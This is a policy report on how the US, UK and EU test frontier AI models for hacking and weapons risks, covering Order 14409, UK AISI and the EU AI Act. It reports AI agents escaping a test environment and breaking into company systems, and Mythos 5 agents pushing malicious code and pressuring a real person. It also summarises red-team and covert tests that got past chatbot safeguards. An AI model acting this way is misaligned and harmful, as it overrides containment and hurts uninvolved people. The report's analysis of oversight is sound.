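The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing process. They were the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult White House officials and NIST, CAISI's parent body. Section 3 sets out the process:

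1. The agencies develop and maintain a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of hacking ability.
2. They set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
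5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not make entirely clear whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that relevant experts outside the process could not catch the agency's mistakes.

The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework it describes. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The period comes before the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access would start on 1 September at the earliest. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks, and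 that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

Trump specified that nothing in section 3 authorises a requirement for developers to get permission before they build or release a model. Writers at the legal journal Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created such a licensing requirement in this order anyway, because he cited no existing law that would allow it and Congress had not passed a new one.

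Section 3 of Trump's order does not name DOE. It provides for the laboratories' involvement only by directing the lead agencies to coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". The NSA may ask Sandia or Livermore to write part of the benchmark, but it doesn't have to, and DOE has no assigned say in the threshold or in which models pass it. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work on the benchmark, and with what resources. A laboratory may already be helping in secret, since the benchmark is classified. The laboratories' clearest public route to testing an unreleased model's hacking ability is still the TRAINS Taskforce, through which CAISI can invite them to join its evaluations.

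### Which models have gone through a review?

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August. The White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, and the White House had still not published the framework in mid-October. The largest developers knew more, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*. This gave the companies some chance to influence how the government would test their models.

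OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model that the government reviewed after finishing the framework. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the review and noted that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it." NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that he found the process productive.

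OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had already classed Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It would be surprising if such a model fell below the NSA's threshold, but the threshold is secret and *Path to Astra* does not mention the government's review, so outsiders do not know what the NSA concluded.

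An earlier model, GPT-5.6, went through an improvised review while officials were still writing the framework. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the model's release (Axios, 2026), and OpenAI complied on 26 June by giving it only to a small group of partners. About two weeks later, the administration cleared a broad launch. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but he did not detail them (Smillie, 2026). Without those details, it's impossible to tell whether the government's testers found a real danger or whether officials and the company mainly negotiated over who could use the model.

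The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply. The left-leaning think tank infers that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

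That may be part of the explanation, but the timing doesn't prove it. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI's wait for government approval before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public is more telling. Section 3 contains no approval step, so officials had more influence over this release than the order gave them.

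### The Mythos test on classified systems

US intelligence agencies have also worked with Anthropic to test the government's own defences. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into" nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him this.

Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, which NDTV carried. The official confirmed that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A real flaw may be of little use to an attacker because outsiders can't reach that part of the system or because another defence blocks the attack. Warner's "broke into" implies that Mythos overcame any such obstacles. His claim was also second-hand, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined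 to comment, so the official's version is safer to rely on.

Even that version is hard to interpret. Neither account specifies whether Mythos started inside the networks, whether it could read the systems' source code, or how much human experts helped it. Inside access, source code and expert help would each make the task easier. The result also depends on both the model's skill and the systems' weakness. A skilled human team might have found the same flaws in a day or missed them for years. Without a human team to compare against, the test doesn't show how much Mythos adds to what attackers can already do.

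More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models for security work, so they had relevant experience, but they also had a reason to play down the danger. If they were right, restricting Mythos would do little to keep this ability from attackers, who could use other models.

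The public accounts of the exercise credit intelligence agencies and Anthropic, and mention no national laboratory.

### What the laboratories do

The laboratories' public projects mostly test or build AI for defence. In April 2026, Livermore and DOE's office for energy cybersecurity launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for electric utilities, grid operators, suppliers and researchers. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload an AI model that supports energy operations and run simulated attacks on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something around it fails. Users can also run the same attacks on several models to compare how well each one resists.

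Mjölnir tests a model's own security, not its ability to attack other systems. If a grid operator uses a model to predict electricity demand, an attacker might feed it slightly false readings so that it predicts too little, or question it until it reveals confidential data. A model that resists both attacks would do well on Mjölnir even if it couldn't hack anything, while one that is very good at hacking might do badly because it is easy to trick. So a good result means a model is safer for a utility to install, but gives the NSA no reason to think it is safe to release.

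The need to upload a model may also limit which models the testbed can test. A utility that pays to use a closed frontier model over the internet has no copy to upload. Unless Mjölnir can also send attacks to a model on its developer's computers, it will mainly suit open-weight models and the smaller, specialised ones that energy companies own.

Other laboratories have related projects, several of them for DOE's energy cybersecurity office. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes two at Sandia, and MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) describes one at Argonne, a DOE laboratory in Illinois.

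| Laboratory | Project | What it does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | STAISYS | Tests AI systems in simulations of critical energy infrastructure | None in ExecutiveGov's account |
| Sandia | C2E2 | Detects and locates cyber attacks on energy systems | 95% accuracy; data preparation cut from about two months to a few hours |
| Argonne, with other laboratories | Model of the power grid | Calculates the many states a grid could be in | 4,000 times faster than most utilities can manage |
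| Pacific Northwest | Work with Anthropic | Used Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant | Anthropic presented it as help for defenders |

C2E2's 95% needs the same caution as the accuracy of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, because real attacks are rare too.

Pacific Northwest came closest to testing a frontier model's ability to attack. Testers could use the same simulated plant to measure that ability properly if they gave several models the same goal, limited the time and human help, and counted how often each succeeded. They might be able to use Sandia's simulations in a similar way. But defenders can learn a lot from one convincing attack, so a project designed for them won't automatically include the repeated attempts under fixed conditions that testers need.

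DOE has a reason to do both. AI-FORTS, its AI research programme for energy security, includes protecting infrastructure from attackers who use AI, and planning that defence well requires knowing what such attackers could do. The Congressional Research Service describes the Secretary of Energy's security partnerships under Memorandum 11 as supporting the aims of Order 14409. The programme and the partnerships could each lead to tests of hacking ability, but neither requires them.

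### How cyber testing differs from nuclear testing

Developers can build serious hacking tests from public material, because a software flaw is most dangerous before its maker knows about it, and publishing the details does much less harm once users have installed a fix. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra on 20 severe, recently disclosed flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, and its staff could see exactly how the model did. The facts behind a nuclear test, by contrast, can stay secret for decades, and Anthropic gets only general results and guidance from NNSA's nuclear tests.

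The NSA still has reasons for secrecy. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) explains that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of models' training data. But she notes that the staff who would have to improve a developer's safeguards may not learn the details of the results if they lack security clearances.

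A classified cyber test can also conflict with making software safer. If the NSA builds a question around an unknown flaw in real software, it has to keep the flaw secret for the question to stay useful, which leaves everyone who runs that software exposed. If it reports the flaw, the maker can fix it, but the question soon becomes public knowledge. Elsewhere in Order 14409, Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to help find flaws and distribute fixes. The NSA has a role in both the benchmark and the clearinghouse, so it may have to choose between them. It can avoid the problem by planting artificial flaws in software that nobody uses, although success on those may not carry over to real systems.

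**The pace of change** makes a larger difference. The physics of a nuclear weapon doesn't change, so a good question from 2024 is still good, but hacking tests become outdated as models improve. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" hacking ability in February 2026 and moved Astra to Critical in September. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so that benchmark can't show how much better the next model is. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built the newer set.

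The NSA will have the same difficulty with its threshold. If it set the threshold in August 2026 just above most existing models, ordinary new models might cross it within a year. The government would then have to review nearly every release or raise the threshold, which would exempt models it had recently considered dangerous enough to examine. Los Alamos and OpenAI needed 17 months to publish one small biology trial, which would be far too long for this work.

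Testing a model's hacking ability can also do damage directly, because the model takes actions on a computer and may take them outside the test. Answers to nuclear questions, by contrast, are text that the testers can lock away. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during tests. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. They include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Testing on a computer with no internet connection is safer still. The weapons laboratories have such systems, but the NSA does too.

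National laboratories have no special advantage for most hacking tests. Developers and private security firms can write the tasks, software can mark many of them, and the NSA holds the most valuable secrets. The Federation of American Scientists named four research centres that could check the NSA's judgements. All four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already work with the defence agencies, and none is a DOE laboratory.

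The laboratories have a much stronger case for doing the testing where hacking could cause physical damage. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to the equipment that controlled it. Few AI companies have a generator they could destroy in a test, and none could lawfully try the same thing on a working power station. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, which is too little to build one for testing.

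This kind of test also bears more directly on catastrophic risk than most. A model that breaks into a web browser may help thieves, but mass harm would more likely come from a long power or water outage. To find out whether a model could cause one, testers need realistic copies of the control systems, as well as engineers who know what would happen after the break-in. The laboratories can supply both if the NSA or CAISI asks.

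## How do other countries arrange government testing?

The United States spreads the testing of AI models across several agencies and depends on NNSA and its laboratories for nuclear knowledge. The United Kingdom has put most of the work in one institute, UK AISI, which employs its own AI researchers and turns to defence and security bodies for secret knowledge. The European Union relies more on law. Since August 2026, its executive arm, the European Commission, has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models, which American and British testers don't have.

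### Who works at UK AISI

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, whereas a contractor runs Los Alamos. UK AISI's parent department may have since changed. Liam Byrne's letter to the institute's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), lists the AI minister under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

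The institute has about 100 staff, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The article puts the government's backing at £360 million (about $480 million), compared with roughly $10 million this year for CAISI. The British figure seems to cover more than one year, but even spread over ten years it would be $48 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

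The money pays for people who can attack a model's safeguards themselves. In one session, four of them asked a chatbot how to make anthrax as a weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. They also got hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours.

By May 2025, the institute had built more than 80 automated tests of models' hacking ability. Its staff found that these often underestimated what a model could do, so they added "expert probing", in which specialists in hacking and AI work on a task with the model. This lets them estimate how much human help the model needs to finish an attack.

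### Where the secret knowledge comes from

AI researchers who get a recipe for a weapon from a chatbot may need other experts to judge whether it would work. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, names three government partners with relevant expertise, as well as "the national security community". The three are the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is the UK's technical authority on cyber security; the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research partnership; and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, whose scientists at Porton Down study defences against chemical and biological weapons.

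Dstl is the closest British counterpart to an American national laboratory in this work. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its collaboration with the institute in February 2025 (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament that the two would work closely on dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that people can use for good or harm.

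The institute lists dual-use science as one of its six fields of risk but left the details out of its research agenda, so outsiders can't tell whether Dstl's scientists write the questions, mark the answers or test models on their own secure computers.

The institute doesn't name the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds Britain's nuclear warheads, as a partner. Its list of risks covers hacking, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, effects on society and the manipulation of people, but not nuclear weapons. The weapons establishment may still be helping, since it would fit under "the national security community" and the institute says it can't publish the full scope of its work.

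Britain could also be leaving nuclear tests to NNSA. The two countries have shared information on nuclear weapons under a treaty since 1958, and American companies make most of the leading closed models. This arrangement would avoid duplicating work, but British officials would depend on another government to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

### What access the institute gets

Developers give their models to UK AISI voluntarily, as they do to CAISI. The institute's agreements include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June 2026, a minister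 told the House of Lords that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before their release.

The institute can have much deeper access to a model than a public chatbot offers. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes an investigation in which staff read the model's raw reasoning to explain an incident in one of their own tests. Agents running on Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a person into approving it. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. It agreed that the attack would do harm and then carried on. When they edited the summary to make clear the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often.

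The institute has no legal right to any of this access. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute still depends on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation.

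### The dispute of September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' finding that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne's committee that Anthropic had not given the model to anyone outside the United States, which suggests the company had not singled out the institute.

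On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

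ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Only weeks earlier, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so any such policy had not always kept it out. That is consistent with the official's claim if American testers went first. The institute can then still test a model before release, but only if the Americans finish early enough. The voluntary US review can last up to 30 days before a model goes even to trusted partners, so a developer in a hurry might leave no time for a second government's tests.

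Reports differ on the purpose. In Stan's account, the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models abroad. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the White House wanted to make sure the models themselves were secure. If the Americans wanted time to repair their own networks, the delay gave them a head start over Britain, their ally. If they were worried about the models' safeguards, they had good reason to let the institute help, since it specialises in breaking safeguards.

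British officials played the matter down in public. The government said that the institute was still working closely with its American partners and both companies, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* summarises a Telegraph report that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington in private and that the White House reversed its position. Narayan said in a speech on 12 October that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

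Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it may understate the interruption. Access returned 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and several models had gone on sale in the meantime.

The reversal restored the old arrangement but made it no more secure for the institute, which now needs the American government's consent as well as the developer's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. It could, for example, help British testing firms meet a common standard or study ways to verify what AI systems are doing.

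### What an evaluation tells the public

On 1 December 2026 the institute published a test of whether models could take over a well-defended company network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the simulated network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike the designers of many hacking exercises, the builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

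Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. The testers told the model to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them, and gave it no further instructions.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
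| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer Astra took just over a third as long as the older one and cost about 40% as much. At $168, an attacker could afford to try the same attack on many networks.

The institute also published caveats to this result. Several test conditions made the attack easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated software defended the network, but no security team was watching, and real defenders might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. One of Windows' protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The testers had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones first. However, the institute acknowledged that the models might have performed better with a larger budget or a human guide, and it didn't measure how much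 the models would help a human attacker.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, immediately used the findings to advise British organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought the newest models could perhaps already break into some British company networks unaided, but warned that the test did not prove they could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation. He expected open-weight (downloadable) models to match Astra during 2027, citing the institute's estimate that they trail the leading models by four to six months.

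UK AISI can publish this much about a hacking test because the network is fictional, but it is more guarded about weapons. In October 2026 it published two studies of biological AI tools. One is on removing dangerous material from the tools' training data, and the other is on whether coding agents could rebuild the tools from a published paper. Both are about controlling these tools, and neither lists which chatbots would help someone make a pathogen.

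### The European Union's legal powers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that UK AISI lacks, to evaluate a general-purpose model in order to check whether its developer is meeting its legal duties. The Commission's AI Office may do this if the documents it has requested don't settle the question. It may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's Order 14110.

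The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

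These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They don't guarantee a test before release, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. They also may not cover every important model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so the Commission would have had trouble arguing that it was on the European market. That September, according to The Next Web, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5, announced in June.

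The European Commission has its own laboratory, the Joint Research Centre, which began as a nuclear research organisation under the Euratom treaty of 1957. Its staff in Karlsruhe analyse nuclear material for inspectors, and other staff study the algorithms of large online platforms. It also supports the AI Office with research on how to assess general-purpose models, but the Commission, not the centre, has the power to open an evaluation.

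Some of its scientists could recognise dangerous advice about handling plutonium. They couldn't judge a weapon design as well as a designer at Livermore, because the EU has no nuclear weapons programme. France has one, but each member state is responsible for its own national security, so the Commission can't order French weapons scientists to mark a model's answers.

### Other institutes

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes somewhat similar to Britain's, according to The Indian Express. France set up its institute in 2025 by linking existing state bodies, including Inria, the national computing research institute, and the national measurement laboratory. The United States also relies on existing laboratories, though neither Inria nor the French measurement laboratory designs weapons.

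Governments also work together on testing. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. An international exercise in 2025 tried out ways to test AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises help institutes agree on methods, but countries can't easily share weapons secrets in them.

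### What each design gains and gives up

America's weapons laboratories can judge answers that nobody else is allowed to see, and AI expertise can't replace that ability. But the public learns almost nothing about the results, and the laboratories have to wait for someone else to obtain the models.

Britain's institute already has the people who run the tests on its staff, so it can start work as soon as a model arrives, as its six-day report on Mythos showed. But it lacks direct control over the weapons knowledge it needs. It also tests mainly foreign companies' products, so an American official can interrupt its work with a request to two firms, which couldn't happen to NNSA.

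Once a model is on the European market, the Commission has a legal right to evaluate it without the developer's agreement. But the Commission still needs people who can recognise a weapons secret in the model's answers, and an evaluation that starts after release may come too late for an open-weight model.

| | US nuclear testing | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home institution | NNSA, with the weapons laboratories it oversees | UK AISI, a government directorate | The Commission's AI Office, with research support from the Joint Research Centre |
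| Source of secret expertise | Its own staff and laboratories | Dstl, the NCSC and other security bodies; no published role for the Atomic Weapons Establishment | None of its own on weapon design; member states keep their secrets |
| Legal power over developers | None to demand a closed model | None | Can demand access and fine a developer that refuses |
| Access before release | Possible under voluntary agreements | Usual until September 2026; testing resumed in October | No general right |
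| Publication practice | Results secret; Anthropic published its test of the classifier | Detailed reports on hacking; much less on chemical and biological weapons | No general duty to publish full test results |

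## Can anyone outside check the results?

The public can check only a small part of the American testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published only a few reports. The exact share made public is unclear, because one report can cover several models and CAISI did not explain what it counts as one evaluation. Even if it had published ten reports, each covering one evaluation, about three quarters of the evaluations would have no public record.

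### What CAISI has published

In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and compared each model's performance with other models'. A government can therefore publish the results of a pre-release test of an American company's model, at least if the company doesn't object.

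CAISI's later reports have focused on Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one of the models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test. The July 2026 assessment covered Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

CAISI has a political reason for this choice, since the Trump administration gave it a larger role in assessing foreign models. The choice is also practical, because CAISI could download DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, which are all open-weight, without signing an agreement that might limit what it published. It needs an agreement to test an unreleased American model, and the Congressional Research Service found that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Results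 from those tests become public only if officials choose to publish them.

In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed claims from unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' abilities. The Kimi K3 assessment followed a month later, so any such order either allowed exceptions or did not cover Chinese models. By November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August.

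According to two former officials quoted in the same article, CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried officials there could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more money. Both could be right, but if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check its findings for signs of interference.

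NIST had already withheld one completed study for reasons that apparently had little to do with security. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said NIST withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too. The exercise dealt largely with disinformation and leaks of private data, not weapons, but an agency that withholds such a report for political reasons could do the same with one on biological risk.

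### What developers say about government tests

Readers can also learn about government tests from system cards, but the developer writes these and decides how much of the testers' work to include. Three developers each handled this differently in 2025.

| Model | Government testers | Access | Findings the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | US and UK institutes | Before release | None from either institute |
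| GPT-5 (August) | CAISI and UK AISI | Before release; UK AISI also saw how the safeguards worked | UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards; no scores for ability |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November) | UK AISI | Before release | None in Google's launch announcement |

Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 card that the two institutes had independently assessed Opus 4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking and autonomy. It did not say what they had concluded, so readers cannot tell from this passage whether the institutes were satisfied or had objections.

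OpenAI disclosed more in the GPT-5 card. CAISI and UK AISI both tested the model's hacking, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards. UK AISI also received prototypes of the safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, OpenAI's policy on biological content and the monitors' written reasoning. With this help, its staff found several ways round the model's own refusals. Most produced answers that a separate monitor flagged, but one got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI said it was fixing the flaw.

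Readers can learn from that passage who tested the safeguards, what inside knowledge the testers had, and that they got past them at least once. It also includes OpenAI's defence that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account. But it contains no conclusion from either institute about whether GPT-5 could help someone make a biological weapon, which is the more important question if the safeguards fail.

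Readers can sometimes compare a developer's summary of test results with the testers' own. UK AISI's reports on hacking, including the one on its test of the Astra models on a simulated company network, describe both the model's successes and the test conditions that favoured it. Since CAISI stopped publishing, readers of a system card have had no new American report to compare it with.

### The framework that the White House kept secret

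The administration has also kept the rules of its newest testing process secret. When it finished the voluntary framework under Order 14409 in early August 2026, it would not say what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or disclose that a model went through one.

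This lets companies choose which reviews the public hears about. Suppose the government reviews ten models and raises serious concerns about three. If the companies mention only the other seven, the public will hear only about reviews that went well. Sam Altman may have been fair to call the review of Astra "productive", but his word alone doesn't show what the reviewers found.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper said the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. Order 14409 forbids a licensing requirement, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework complies with that limit without seeing the text.

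Another non-profit, Protect Democracy, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It filed the request on 7 August and sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Berg (2026) in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. It also wanted to know who took part, how companies were chosen and what legal authority supported the reviews. A White House spokesperson replied that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

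The government answered the request on 30 October with a letter withholding all 30 records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter. The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

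To withhold the framework itself, the government relied on the Act's exemptions for properly classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged communications within the government. The last looks like the weakest ground, because courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide a policy they have adopted. The government could reply that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so isn't that kind of policy. The classification claim is harder to challenge, since judges usually defer to officials on national security.

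The Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government said none of the 60 pages contained any such part. That is a strong claim given that private companies take part in the process, and especially since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all commented on a draft. The framework may contain a secret threshold for hacking ability, but it presumably also covers ordinary procedure, such as whom a developer should contact and what it should hand over. A judge could examine the pages in private and order the release of any such parts.

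### How GAO tested four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took a much more open approach in a report released on 18 November 2026. Its investigators had used ordinary accounts to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring without telling the companies, and they needed no agreement with anyone.

GAO chose the four platforms because they were among the most widely used. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about damaging the electrical grid. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced information for an attack in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

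GAO staff checked the chatbots' answers through research, surveillance of the proposed targets and interviews with experts. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that a bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive design would detonate. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but it did not test some instructions for safety reasons. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO also found errors, including inaccurate maps and a date when the expected event was not taking place.

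The safeguards stopped many of the requests. One company told GAO that, of the more than 300 prompts they discussed, about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had received less harmful suggestions. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, replies that the investigators still got the information they were after.

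Repeated attempts can defeat a good safeguard. If each of 300 prompts independently had a 1% chance of getting through, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. Real prompts aren't independent, and an attacker may need several useful answers, but a high refusal rate is still poor evidence that a persistent user will fail.

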